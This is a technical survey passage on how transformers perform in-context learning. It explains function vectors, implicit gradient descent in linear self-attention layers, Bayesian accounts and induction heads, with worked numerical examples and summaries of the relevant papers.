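# Function vectors and implicit gradient descent as accounts of in-context learning

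## In-context learning and what would count as explaining it

In-context learning (ICL) is a language model's performance of a task shown by examples in its prompt, while the model's weights, the numbers that training settled, stay as they were. A short prompt is enough to see it:

> hot → cold, tall → short, early →

Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a large language model will usually continue with "late". The first two pairs are demonstrations, and "early" is the query, the input whose output the model has to supply. The prompt doesn't state that the task is to give opposites. If the demonstrations are "hot → chaud, tall → grand" instead, the same model with the same weights will tend to produce "tôt".

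ICL became widely known through GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and typically gave it between 10 and 100 demonstrations. Fine-tuning, the older way to fit a model to a task, continues training on thousands of examples and changes the weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a full few-shot prompt. In a footnote, Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or identifies one from its training. Researchers now call the first possibility task learning and the second task recognition. Antonyms are common in ordinary text, so the model could be relying purely on recognition in the prompt above.

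Some researchers use "in-context learning" more broadly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the term to mean that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measures this by comparing the error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. The dispute between the gradient descent and function vector accounts mostly concerns the narrower, few-shot sense.

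The model's weights are identical in the English and the French case, so the difference between "late" and "tôt" must lie in the activations, the temporary numbers the model computes during a forward pass (one run over the prompt). An explanation of ICL has to specify what those activations hold, how the fixed weights produce them, and how the weights then turn them into an answer.

### The machinery

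A transformer, the type of network behind these models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. At every token position a running vector then passes up through the layers, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. For the last position in the prompt, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step at layer ℓ as

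hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

Here hₗ is the residual stream after the layer, mₗ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), and aₗⱼ is the output of its j-th attention head. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a probability for every possible next token. Because each layer adds its outputs to the residual stream, a researcher can subtract one head's contribution or add a vector from outside the computation, then measure the effect on later layers.

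Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information between positions, so anything the demonstrations contribute to the answer has to pass through them. A head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by a fixed matrix to get a query vector q (unrelated to the query of a prompt). Two other matrices give a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ for the current position and each earlier one. The dot product of q with kᵢ is the score for position i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head weights each value by its share and adds them up, and a final matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. Linear self-attention leaves out the softmax and weights the values by the scores themselves, so the output before the final matrix is Σᵢ (kᵢ·q) vᵢ. Theorists can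 analyse this simpler form exactly.

The MLP works on one position at a time, so it can transform what an attention head has moved to that position but cannot bring in information from other positions. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it, so that a sequence A B … A continues with B. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about the previous token into each position. The induction head can then find a position whose previous token matches the current one and copy the token at that position. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, and they proposed that these heads might account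 for most ICL in large models. Literal copying fails on the antonym prompt, where the current token is the arrow and copying would produce "cold" or "short", the words that followed earlier arrows. Olsson and colleagues' proposal therefore depends on a looser version of the mechanism, in which the match and the completion need only be similar to the earlier ones in some internal space.

Gradient descent, the other ingredient, is the usual procedure for training a model: compute how the error changes with each weight, then move the weights a little way in the direction that reduces it. The simplest case is a linear model that predicts Wx for an input x. For N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, take the squared loss

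L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

and one step with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Suppose the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), W starts at 0 and η is 0.1. The errors are −3 and −6, so ΔW = 0.05 × (3 + 12) = 0.75. For a new input of 4, the model now predicts 3 instead of 0. The right answer is 12, and further steps would bring the prediction closer to it.

### Two mechanisms and a third description

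Implicit gradient descent is the claim that the forward pass computes what gradient descent steps on the demonstrations would produce, without altering any stored weight. The 0.75 in the example would never appear as a weight of the transformer. It would affect only the activations, and the answer to the query would be the prediction of an inner model that the demonstrations had corrected. Von Oswald and colleagues state this as a hypothesis about transformers trained to predict the next element of a sequence, though they expect their results on linear self-attention to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Implicit gradient descent is often discussed alongside a weaker notion, the implicit weight update. This is a change to the weights that would make the model give the same output without the context as it gives with the context and its real weights. Such a change may exist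 even if gradient descent would not have produced it.

On the function-vector account, the demonstrations pick out a task. A few attention heads write a compact vector for "antonym" into the residual stream, and later layers carry out the task on "early". Todd and colleagues define the function vector (FV) as the sum of the average outputs of a few heads on prompts for one task. They choose these heads, the FV heads, for their large causal effect on recovering the demonstrated task. Adding the vector to a prompt without demonstrations can trigger the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, instead take a whole hidden state, the residual stream of a few-shot prompt at one layer, and insert it into another prompt. They call this state a task vector, a term that in model editing refers to a difference between two sets of weights.

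The third common description is Bayesian. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that a document usually sticks to a theme, so that a model trained to continue documents must infer the theme from what it has read. A few-shot prompt sets the same problem. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the likely theme is nationality, and "Marie Curie was" should continue with "Polish". In their notation,

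p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The model's prediction averages over the concepts that might have generated the prompt, and each demonstration shifts the average. If every demonstration is four times as probable under "antonym" as under a rival concept, five of them favour "antonym" by 1,024 to 1. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept comes to dominate the average in this way if the pretraining distribution is a synthetic mixture of hidden Markov models (simple random processes that emit tokens), the concepts differ enough, and the model has fitted the distribution exactly. Their proof does not guarantee the same result for models trained on real text.

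The Bayesian view describes what the model infers and leaves the mechanism open. Xie and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads, on their synthetic data, and those showed ICL too. So the Bayesian view does not directly compete with either mechanism. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still lists gradient descent, Bayesian inference, induction heads and function vectors as complementary accounts. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) tries to join them by treating function vectors as the compressed state of a Bayesian inference that attention and MLPs update layer by layer.

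### Four claims that are easy to run together

The claim that "transformers learn in context by gradient descent" can mean at least four things, each of which requires different evidence. The same is true of claims that name any other algorithm.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| A transformer could implement the algorithm | A proof that exhibits suitable weights |
| A trained transformer matches it in behaviour | Comparison of outputs on inputs where rival algorithms disagree |
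| The transformer's weights or activations carry it out | Inspection of the weights, decoding of intermediate quantities, interventions on them |
| A text-pretrained model relies on it | Interventions on that model, on ordinary tasks, including removal of the supposed mechanism |

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, distinguish the first three more carefully than most. They prove that a transformer of constant depth can carry out one gradient step on one example with a hidden vector whose size grows in proportion to d, the dimension of the inputs. With a hidden vector of order d², it can instead perform one exact update of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Because the same architecture can implement either procedure, this kind of proof is not evidence for one over the other and doesn't show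 which one training will find.

To compare behaviour, Akyürek and colleagues average the squared difference between two procedures' predictions over many random datasets and queries. The result depends heavily on the choice of datasets. In the example with (1, 3) and (2, 6), an exact least-squares solution predicts 12 for the input 4. Gradient descent predicts 3 after one step, but after enough steps it also predicts 12, and the outputs no longer distinguish the two. Akyürek and colleagues therefore set problems in which the demonstrations do not determine the answer, so that different valid learning rules give different predictions.

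Even perfect agreement on every input would not establish the mechanism. For example, selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and swaps it to the front of the unsorted part, while insertion sort takes the next number and slides it back into place among those already in order. Both turn 3, 4, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4, and they agree on every other list, so their outputs can't distinguish them. Intervening partway through can. After one round, the list is 1, 4, 3, 2 under selection sort and still 3, 4, 1, 2 under insertion sort. If the first number is then changed to 9, selection sort ends with 9, 2, 3, 4 because it never returns to the first position, while insertion sort ends with 1, 2, 9, 4.

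Trained networks can also behave identically while differing internally. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that reliably carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Different unit counts are weaker evidence of different mechanisms than different algorithms would be, but they do show that a network's internals can't be inferred from its accuracy alone.

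### Interventions and their limits

In a transformer, the equivalent of overwriting the 9 is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another run to measure its causal effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two directions. A researcher can run the antonym prompt and a corrupted copy with its answers shuffled ("hot → short, tall → cold, early →"), then copy a head's output from the intact run into the corrupted one. If "late" comes back, that activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether the intact activation was necessary. Ablation is a blunter version of this second test. It removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, to see what depends on it.

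Restoring a component and corrupting it can give different results. If a behaviour needs two heads, restoring only one has no effect, while corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either head is enough, corrupting only one changes nothing. Real models contain backup heads of roughly this kind, which take over when another head fails; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss. A small effect from ablation is therefore poor evidence that a component plays no part. All these results also hold only for the kind of prompts the researcher tested.

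Internal evidence may not single out one explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an exhaustive search over candidate explanations in tiny MLPs that had learned Boolean functions. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms were causally aligned with the same network. It is unclear whether the problem is as bad in language models, but a match between an algorithm and some activations should count as weaker evidence if nobody has tested rival algorithms.

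In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) direct their strongest criticism at extending the gradient descent account to models pretrained on text. Much of the evidence for implicit gradient descent comes from small transformers trained only on sequences of regression examples. Each sequence already has the form of a few-shot prompt, which is rare in the text that language models learn from. Even if suitable weights exist, training on text may not produce them. Shen and colleagues count an algorithm as equivalent to in-context learning only if, for every choice of demonstrations and query, the model it yields gives the same output from the query alone as the original model gives from the demonstrations and query together. A systematic mismatch, such as a difference in sensitivity to the order of demonstrations, refutes that equivalence,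 while a match would show only that the outputs agree. The hypothesis they attack covers any pretrained transformer and any well-defined task, so refuting it leaves open whether some models use gradient descent on some tasks.

Olsson and colleagues graded their own case for induction heads along similar lines. They call the evidence strong and causal for small attention-only models, where removing the heads greatly reduced ICL, but medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads produce most ICL in large models.

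The function vector account rests on interventions on text-pretrained models. A patched activation already contains the results of every earlier layer, so a patch that restores the task shows where a usable summary of the task is located, but not how the model computed it. Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they explain neither how the task vector forms nor how later layers use it. In principle, earlier layers could build the vector by something like gradient descent, and then both accounts would be true of the same forward pass. The accounts differ on whether a model could learn a rule that was absent from its training. An inner model fitted to the demonstrations could in principle capture the rule, whereas a vector that only selects among known tasks could not.

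## How one attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent

The clearest case for implicit gradient descent comes from a model with a single attention head, no softmax and no MLP, applied to a prompt made of numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues found weights that make this model reproduce one gradient step exactly. When they trained such a model on regression problems, it learned almost the same weights. By contrast, the construction of Akyürek and colleagues needs several layers in sequence, with MLPs, to carry out a single step.

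### Changing the data instead of the weights

A gradient step changes a model's weights, whereas an attention layer can change only the vectors at the token positions. The construction gets around this by rearranging the loss. For the linear model Wx and the squared loss L(W) introduced earlier, one step with learning rate η is

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

and the loss after the step is

L(W + ΔW) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖(W + ΔW)xᵢ − yᵢ‖² = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − (yᵢ − ΔWxᵢ)‖²

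The last expression moves the term ΔWxᵢ from the prediction to the target. Changing W to W + ΔW and keeping the labels gives the same loss as keeping W and subtracting ΔWxᵢ from each label yᵢ. Because the labels are part of the prompt, they are in the residual stream, where a layer can change them.

The amount to subtract at position j is

ΔWxⱼ = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ)

because xᵢᵀxⱼ is the dot product of two inputs. Linear self-attention computes Σᵢ (kᵢ·q) vᵢ, which has the same shape. If the query vector q is xⱼ, the keys are the inputs xᵢ and the values are the errors Wxᵢ − yᵢ, then the attention sum is the gradient step, apart from the sign and the factor η/N.

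### The matrices

In Proposition 1, von Oswald and colleagues give matrices that produce these keys, queries and values. They assume that every token contains both an input and its label, eⱼ = (xⱼ, yⱼ). W₀ is the inner linear model's starting weights, and I is an identity matrix.

| Matrix | Block form (rows separated by semicolons) | Effect on a vector (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Key, W_K | [I 0; 0 0] | (x, 0) |
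| Query, W_Q | [I 0; 0 0] | (x, 0) |
| Value, W_V | [0 0; W₀ −I] | (0, W₀x − y) |
| Projection, P | (η/N) I | (η/N)(x, y) |

The key and query matrices erase the label, so attention scores compare inputs only. The value matrix computes the inner model's error on a demonstration. When the layer adds its output to the residual stream, each token becomes

(xⱼ, yⱼ) + (η/N) Σᵢ (0, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·xⱼ) = (xⱼ, yⱼ − ΔWxⱼ)

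and every label has moved by exactly the amount that the rearranged loss requires.

The layer updates the query token in the same way. The token's label slot starts at −W₀x and ends at −(W₀ + ΔW)x, so flipping the sign gives the inner model's prediction after the step. W₀ is part of the transformer's fixed weights, while ΔW appears only in products with the inputs.

Strictly, the sum runs over only the demonstrations, not the query token. Including the query token makes no difference if W₀ is zero, because its label slot and therefore its value vector are then zero. Other matrices also work, because the layer's output depends on the matrices only through the products PW_V and W_KᵀW_Q, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves the output unchanged.

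### Two steps by hand

Take the demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow the rule y = 2x, and the query 3, whose true answer is 6. Let the inner model start at W₀ = 0 with η = 0.2. Its errors are −2 and −4, so

ΔW = −(0.2/2) × [(−2)(1) + (−4)(2)] = 1

and the updated model predicts 1 × 3 = 3.

Attention reaches the same number without computing the weight. The keys are 1 and 2 and the query vector is 3, so the scores are 3 and 6. If the values are the labels 2 and 4, the weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives 3. In the actual construction, the values are the errors −2 and −4, so the query's label slot becomes −3, and the final sign change makes it 3.

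A second layer with identical weights performs a second step. It can do so because the first layer has also changed the labels of the demonstrations:

| | First demonstration | Second demonstration | Query token | Prediction | Weight of the equivalent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 | 1 |
| After two layers | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 | 1.5 |

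The labels now hold the differences between the original labels and the inner model's predictions. In the second layer, the weighted sum is 3 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 15, which raises the prediction by 1.5 to 4.5. Each further layer would halve the remaining distance to 6. With a learning rate of η = 0.4, a single step would have reached 6, while with any η above 0.8, repeated steps would move the prediction further and further away from 6.

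### Whether training finds the step

The construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training would produce them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear self-attention layer on prompts with ten demonstrations and ten-dimensional inputs. They drew each input coordinate uniformly between −1 and 1, drew a new weight vector from a standard normal distribution for every prompt, and computed the labels from it without noise. They used Adam to reduce the layer's squared error on the query's label, with 2,048 newly sampled prompts per update. As a control, they built a second layer directly from Proposition 1, with W₀ = 0 and the learning rate that gave the lowest average loss over 10,000 problems.

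The comparison between the two layers used 10,000 validation problems and three measures: the distance between their predictions, the cosine similarity between their sensitivities, and the distance between their sensitivities. A sensitivity is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the query input. A linear layer's prediction is linear in that input, so the derivative is the weight vector of the inner model, and the second and third measures compare the inner models directly. The trained layer reached the same loss as the gradient step, and the two inner models were almost perfectly aligned.

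Similar outputs can come from different weights, so the researchers also compared the weights. Scaling one of the layer's two matrix products up and the other down by the same factor doesn't change its output, so they first corrected for this scaling, using one number taken from the diagonal of the trained key-query product. After that correction, the trained matrices looked like the constructed ones. They also averaged the trained and constructed products, and a layer using the averages had the same loss as either original. This is a demanding test because averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function often gives a network that computes a different one.

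Both layers' losses rose steeply when the inputs came from a wider interval than the one used in training. The worked example shows why a gradient step should behave like this. Doubling the inputs turns the demonstrations into (2, 4) and (4, 8). With η still at 0.2, one step moves the weight from 0 to 4, past the correct value of 2, and the prediction for the query 3 is 12. An exact least-squares solver would still predict 6, so the shared failure counts against the idea that the trained layer had learned to solve the regression exactly. The two layers also matched when von Oswald and colleagues rescaled the weight vectors used to generate the labels, and when they drew inputs from normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, which were not used in training.

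The layer was trained for a single application. When it was applied repeatedly, the loss quickly diverged, as it did for repeated gradient steps with the same learning rate. Multiplying each update by 0.75 made both procedures reduce the loss steadily over 50 steps.

This is evidence for the third of the four claims separated earlier, that the weights of a trained transformer carry out the algorithm. The evidence covers one linear layer on one family of problems. Several layers trained in the same way generally do better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Their behavior is closer to GD++, a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs.

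Even a perfect match can't favour "gradient descent" over "similarity-weighted sum" as the description of a single layer, because the two are the same formula when W₀ is zero. The prediction is then (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), a sum of the demonstrated labels weighted by how similar their inputs are to the query. Statisticians call this type of sum kernel smoothing, which involves neither a model with weights nor descent on a loss. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge the equivalence and argue that the smoothing view is limited because it comes from looking at only one layer. With more layers, the labels change from one step to the next, as in the table above, and a single sum of the original labels, weighted by a fixed measure of similarity, no longer describes the whole computation.

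### The best that one linear layer can do

Two theoretical papers explain why training should lead to this formula. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, consider one linear self-attention head and prompts with noisy labels. The inputs and the hidden weight vector are drawn from standard normal distributions, which treat all directions alike. They prove that with any layer weights that minimise the expected loss, the layer outputs η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x) for some positive η, which is one gradient step from zero on the summed squared error.

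The proof starts from the best prediction that any method could make. For these prompts it is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance σ²,

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the demonstrated inputs and y collects their labels. Mahankali and colleagues show that the layer's loss is a constant plus the average squared distance between ŵ and the weight vector that the layer effectively applies to the query. The layer can't reach ŵ, because a matrix inverse is a far more complicated function of the inputs than one layer of multiplications and additions can express. They then replace ŵ in the loss by the simpler vector ηXᵀy and prove that this changes the loss only by a constant. A layer can produce ηXᵀy exactly, so the minimum lies there.

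Symmetry makes the replacement possible. A set of labels and its negative are equally likely, so every average that contains an odd power of the labels is zero. Rotating all the inputs also leaves the distribution unchanged, so the remaining averages are multiples of the identity matrix. Choosing the single number η is therefore enough to make them agree.

The theorem identifies the minimum of the loss but doesn't establish that training reaches it. Mahankali and colleagues credit Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett with proving, in concurrent work, that a one-layer linear transformer converges to the minimum under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps.

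Real inputs rarely vary equally in all directions. If one direction varies much more than another, a single learning rate is too large for the first or too small for the second. Preconditioning corrects this by multiplying the gradient by a matrix that sets a separate step size for each direction. Mahankali and colleagues prove that for normally distributed inputs with covariance matrix C, and hidden weights with covariance C⁻¹, the best linear attention layer takes one gradient step with C⁻¹ as the preconditioner.

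Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, had reached a similar result shortly before. They assume labels without noise and hidden weights that vary equally in all directions, whatever the covariance of the inputs. For a direction in which the inputs have variance λᵢ, their optimal preconditioner multiplies the gradient by

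1 / [((N + 1)/N) λᵢ + (1/N) Σₖ λₖ]

where N is the number of demonstrations and the sum runs over all directions. Suppose there are two directions, with variances 4 and 1. For very long prompts the multipliers approach 1/4 and 1, the inverse variances. With ten demonstrations they are 1/4.9 and 1/1.6, or about 0.20 and 0.63. Both are smaller, and they differ by a factor of about 3 instead of 4. The second term in the denominator acts as a regulariser: it makes the step more cautious when few demonstrations are available to estimate the rule.

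The product of the key and query matrices stores this preconditioner. Training across many prompts fixes both the preconditioner and the learning rate, so the layer computes only the gradient from the demonstrations in the current prompt. If the inputs at test time have a different covariance from those in training, the layer still applies the same preconditioner.

When all directions have variance 1, the formula of Ahn and colleagues reduces to N/(N + d + 1), where d is the number of dimensions. Ten demonstrations in ten dimensions give a learning rate of 10/21. The best possible step then leaves 11/21, or about 52%, of the squared error of always predicting zero. Yet ten noiseless demonstrations normally determine the rule completely, so solving the equations would leave no error. A single linear layer carries out a gradient step because it can do no better with the prompt, even though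 the step is a poor way to solve the problem.

Mahankali and colleagues support the same conclusion with a third theorem, in which a nonlinear function, such as a neural network with random weights, generates the labels. The family of functions must be symmetric under rotation of the inputs and under a change of sign. The best linear layer still takes one gradient step on a linear regression loss. They suggest that the architecture prevents the layer from using more complex structure. The one-layer result therefore reflects the limits of the layer at least as much as the nature of the task, and it gives little reason to expect that a larger model, which can implement other algorithms, would also use gradient descent.

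### Putting the softmax back

The construction drops the softmax that ordinary language models use. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained softmax heads on the same problems. A single head could not match the gradient step, even after they tuned the learning rate and the initial weights, but two heads closed most of the gap.

The second head cancels the average label that softmax adds to the output. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which is about 1 + s for a score s close to zero. A gradient step needs only the s, but the 1 adds an equal share of every label, whatever the query is. In the worked example, multiplying the scores 3 and 6 by 0.01 gives softmax shares of about 0.4925 and 0.5075, so the weighted sum of the labels 2 and 4 is 3.015. Most of this is the average label, 3. A second head with the sign of its scores reversed gives 2.985. Subtracting this from the first head's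 output removes the average and leaves 0.03. If the query were 6 instead of 3, the difference would be 0.06. The difference thus grows in proportion to the query, as a gradient step's prediction does, and a large output weight can scale it up. The correspondence isn't exact. Because the shares sum to one, each label is weighted by how far its score lies above the average score, which agrees with the plain gradient step only if the demonstrated inputs average to zero.

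The two-head layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained fits this explanation, because the unwanted entries in the two heads' matrices had opposite signs and almost cancelled. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examined the same effect in more detail, with five-dimensional inputs and 40 noisy demonstrations. A single softmax head learned to average the labels, giving more weight to those whose inputs were close to the query. With two or more heads, training sorted the heads into a positive and a negative group and shrank the multiplier on the scores from about 0.52 to about 0.13, which keeps the exponential closer to a straight line. Together the heads approximated what He and colleagues call a debiased gradient step. The heads' error stayed above that of the best ridge regression by a roughly constant factor.

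In these experiments, softmax also had the advantage that the trained models kept improving on prompts longer than those in training. Linear attention needs an explicit correction for length, because the sum over demonstrations grows with their number while the factor 1/N in the construction is fixed in the weights.

The second head matters less when the prompt is long. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2025) uses the fact that, for independent and normally distributed tokens centred on zero, the output of a softmax head becomes a linear function of the query as the prompt grows without limit. It bounds the difference at finite lengths and proves that the difference stays controlled throughout training, so results about linear attention carry over to softmax attention if the prompt is long enough. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026)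 shows that, in the limit, the output of one head points in the direction of one gradient step from zero, computed on the whole distribution of examples, though its size includes an extra factor that depends on the query. These results are consistent with the failure of a single head on prompts with ten demonstrations. But they offer limited support for few-shot prompting of language models, where prompts are usually short and their tokens are neither independent nor normally distributed.

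Other nonlinearities also make a difference. Ahn and colleagues replaced the softmax with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. They proved that, with one restriction on the weights, the optimal matrices have the same form as in the linear case, up to scale. The computation is no longer exactly a gradient step, because demonstrations whose scores have the wrong sign drop out of the sum. Von Oswald and colleagues added LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector before attention in standard transformers, and found that it lowered both the accuracy and the match with gradient descent.

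### Separate tokens for inputs and labels

Proposition 1 also assumes that each token contains both an input and its label. In an ordinary prompt, an input such as "hot" and its label "cold" occupy different positions, and a layer can't compute an error at a position that holds only one of them. In Proposition 3, von Oswald and colleagues add an earlier attention layer that combines the two in one token.

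In this version the tokens alternate between inputs and labels, and each token includes a position code. The first layer's key matrix extracts each token's position code. Its query matrix shifts the current token's code by one, so the score is high for the next token and zero elsewhere. The value matrix supplies the next token's label and subtracts the current token's position code. When the layer adds the result to the residual stream, the label replaces the position code, so one token holds both the input and its label. The next layer can then take the gradient step as before. The old label tokens remain in the sequence, but an additional pair of heads can set them to zero.

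To test whether training produces such a layer, von Oswald and colleagues trained a model with two attention layers on prompts with alternating tokens. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, rather than the two expected if both layers had taken one. Training took about ten times as long as in the single-token experiment, and its speed varied widely between random starting points. Shortly before the loss dropped to the one-step level, the first layer's output at each position became very sensitive to the neighbouring token, while remaining insensitive to the others. This timing is consistent with the first layer copying the neighbouring token and the second taking the gradient step. The evidence is correlational, since they did not test what happens when the copying is removed, and they call the findings preliminary.

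The experiment worked only with a softmax in the first layer. A softmax can give nearly all of its weight to one position, which makes copying easy. So sharp attention suits copying, while close to linear attention suits the gradient step.

In this construction, an input token attends to the label that follows it. Language models such as GPT-3 allow attention only to earlier positions, so in them the label's token would have to copy in the input before it, as the first half of an induction head does with the previous token. The second half of an induction head resembles the gradient step itself. Suppose that every distinct token is a vector with a single 1 in its own place and zeros elsewhere. The dot product xᵢ·x is then 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't, so a gradient step from zero returns a scaled sum of the labels that followed earlier copies of the query. If there was one earlier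 copy, the result is the token that followed it, which is also what an induction head would predict. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest on similar grounds that induction heads could be a special case of in-context gradient descent. For one layer, in-context gradient descent could equally be described as a form of induction head. Olsson and colleagues' looser induction heads, which match similar tokens instead of identical ones, come close to the similarity-weighted sum discussed above.

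### Training on nothing but regression

The remaining assumption is that each training prompt in these experiments contains a single new linear rule and that the loss depends only on the answer to the query. The layer can therefore lower its loss only by fitting a rule to the demonstrations.

Even within regression, the variety of rules in training affects how closely the layer aligns with gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by training on a fixed set of problems instead of continually generating new ones. With a very small set, such as 128 problems, the trained layer failed to align with gradient descent. With more than about 2,000, alignment was almost perfect. A layer trained repeatedly on the same few rules can do well by adapting to them, which makes a general procedure less necessary.

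None of the theorems covers training on ordinary text, where tasks recur and are rarely linear. Shen and colleagues also object that the weights of actual language models do not look like those in the construction.

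## What transformers trained on regression problems compute

A single linear attention layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent, but a deeper model can implement other algorithms. The stacked linear attention layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained behaved more like GD++ than plain gradient descent.

### Gradient descent on transformed inputs

The one-layer construction changes only the labels. In GD++, an extra block in the value matrix, and a separate scale −γ in the projection, make the same head change the inputs as well:

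xⱼ ← xⱼ − γ Σᵢ xᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ) = (I − γXXᵀ)xⱼ

The columns of X are the demonstrated inputs, and training sets the number γ. The query's input changes in the same way. Each layer takes its gradient step with the inputs it receives, so the change only helps the next layer. It can't help a one-layer model, which is consistent with training having produced a plain gradient step in that model.

The transformation helps because it evens out the curvature of the loss. The curvature in each direction is an eigenvalue λ of XXᵀ. The larger the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, called the condition number, the worse a single learning rate suits all directions. With eigenvalues 4 and 1, the best single rate reduces the error to 60% of its previous size with each step. Transforming the inputs replaces λ with λ(1 − γλ)². If γ is 0.1, the eigenvalues become 1.44 and 0.81, and the best rate reduces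 the error to 28% with each step.

Too large a γ is harmful because a direction with λ = 1/γ ends up with no curvature, so the inner model can't learn it. Von Oswald and colleagues found a largest eigenvalue of about 7.7 across 10,000 problems with 25 demonstrations each. The γ they read off the trained weights was 0.099, so curvature would vanish at an eigenvalue of about 10, which is above that maximum. Condition numbers rose very quickly above γ = 0.1.

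The best evidence for GD++ comes from a looped model, which applies one layer twice with the same weights. Early in training, the model resembled plain gradient descent. By the end it matched GD++ much more closely, including on inputs and labels scaled beyond the training range. Its weights also matched, since averaging them with hand-built GD++ weights did not raise the loss.

The result is weaker for a five-layer model with separate weights in each layer. Von Oswald and colleagues gave GD++ its own learning rate and γ for each layer, ten numbers in all, and its predictions and sensitivities then matched the model's almost perfectly. But averaging the weights now raised the loss. They attribute this to rescaling, since one layer can shrink a quantity that another enlarges, and their simple correction doesn't account for that. They may well be right, but the five-layer claim then rests on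 comparing outputs. Both procedures also had a loss close to zero, and any two accurate solvers of a noiseless problem will agree. Tests outside the training range are more informative here, and in those tests the match got worse for the deeper models.

### Rules that are not linear

Gradient descent on a linear model can't fit a curve, however many steps it takes. In their Proposition 2, von Oswald and colleagues get around this by putting an MLP before the attention layer. If the MLP turns each input x into a vector of features m(x), the layer can take a gradient step on

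(1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W m(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

The inner model is still linear in W, but its predictions can curve with x.

"Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" compares a trained transformer with a gradient descent control on sine waves. Each prompt had ten points from a wave with a new amplitude and phase, with inputs between −5 and 5. The transformer embedded each point in 40 dimensions, then applied an MLP with 160 hidden units and one linear attention layer. The control had a hand-built gradient step in place of the trained attention layer, with the MLP trained around it. Both models started from the same random weights. After training, they predicted nearly the same curve before adapting to a prompt, and nearly the same curves after adapting.

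In this account, only W depends on the prompt. Training fixes the features, so the model can use the demonstrations to fit a new wave only as far as those features can express it. The MLP in the experiment also received the labels, which the standard version of this scheme doesn't allow.

### The answer that large models reach

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, had already set up a more ordinary version of the problem, with inputs and labels as separate tokens and 20-dimensional inputs from a normal distribution. They compared their trained transformers with three simple methods: least squares, which is the best possible estimator when the labels have no noise; averaging the labels of the nearest neighbours; and estimating the weight vector by averaging yᵢxᵢ, which amounts to a gradient step from zero. The transformers came close to least squares.

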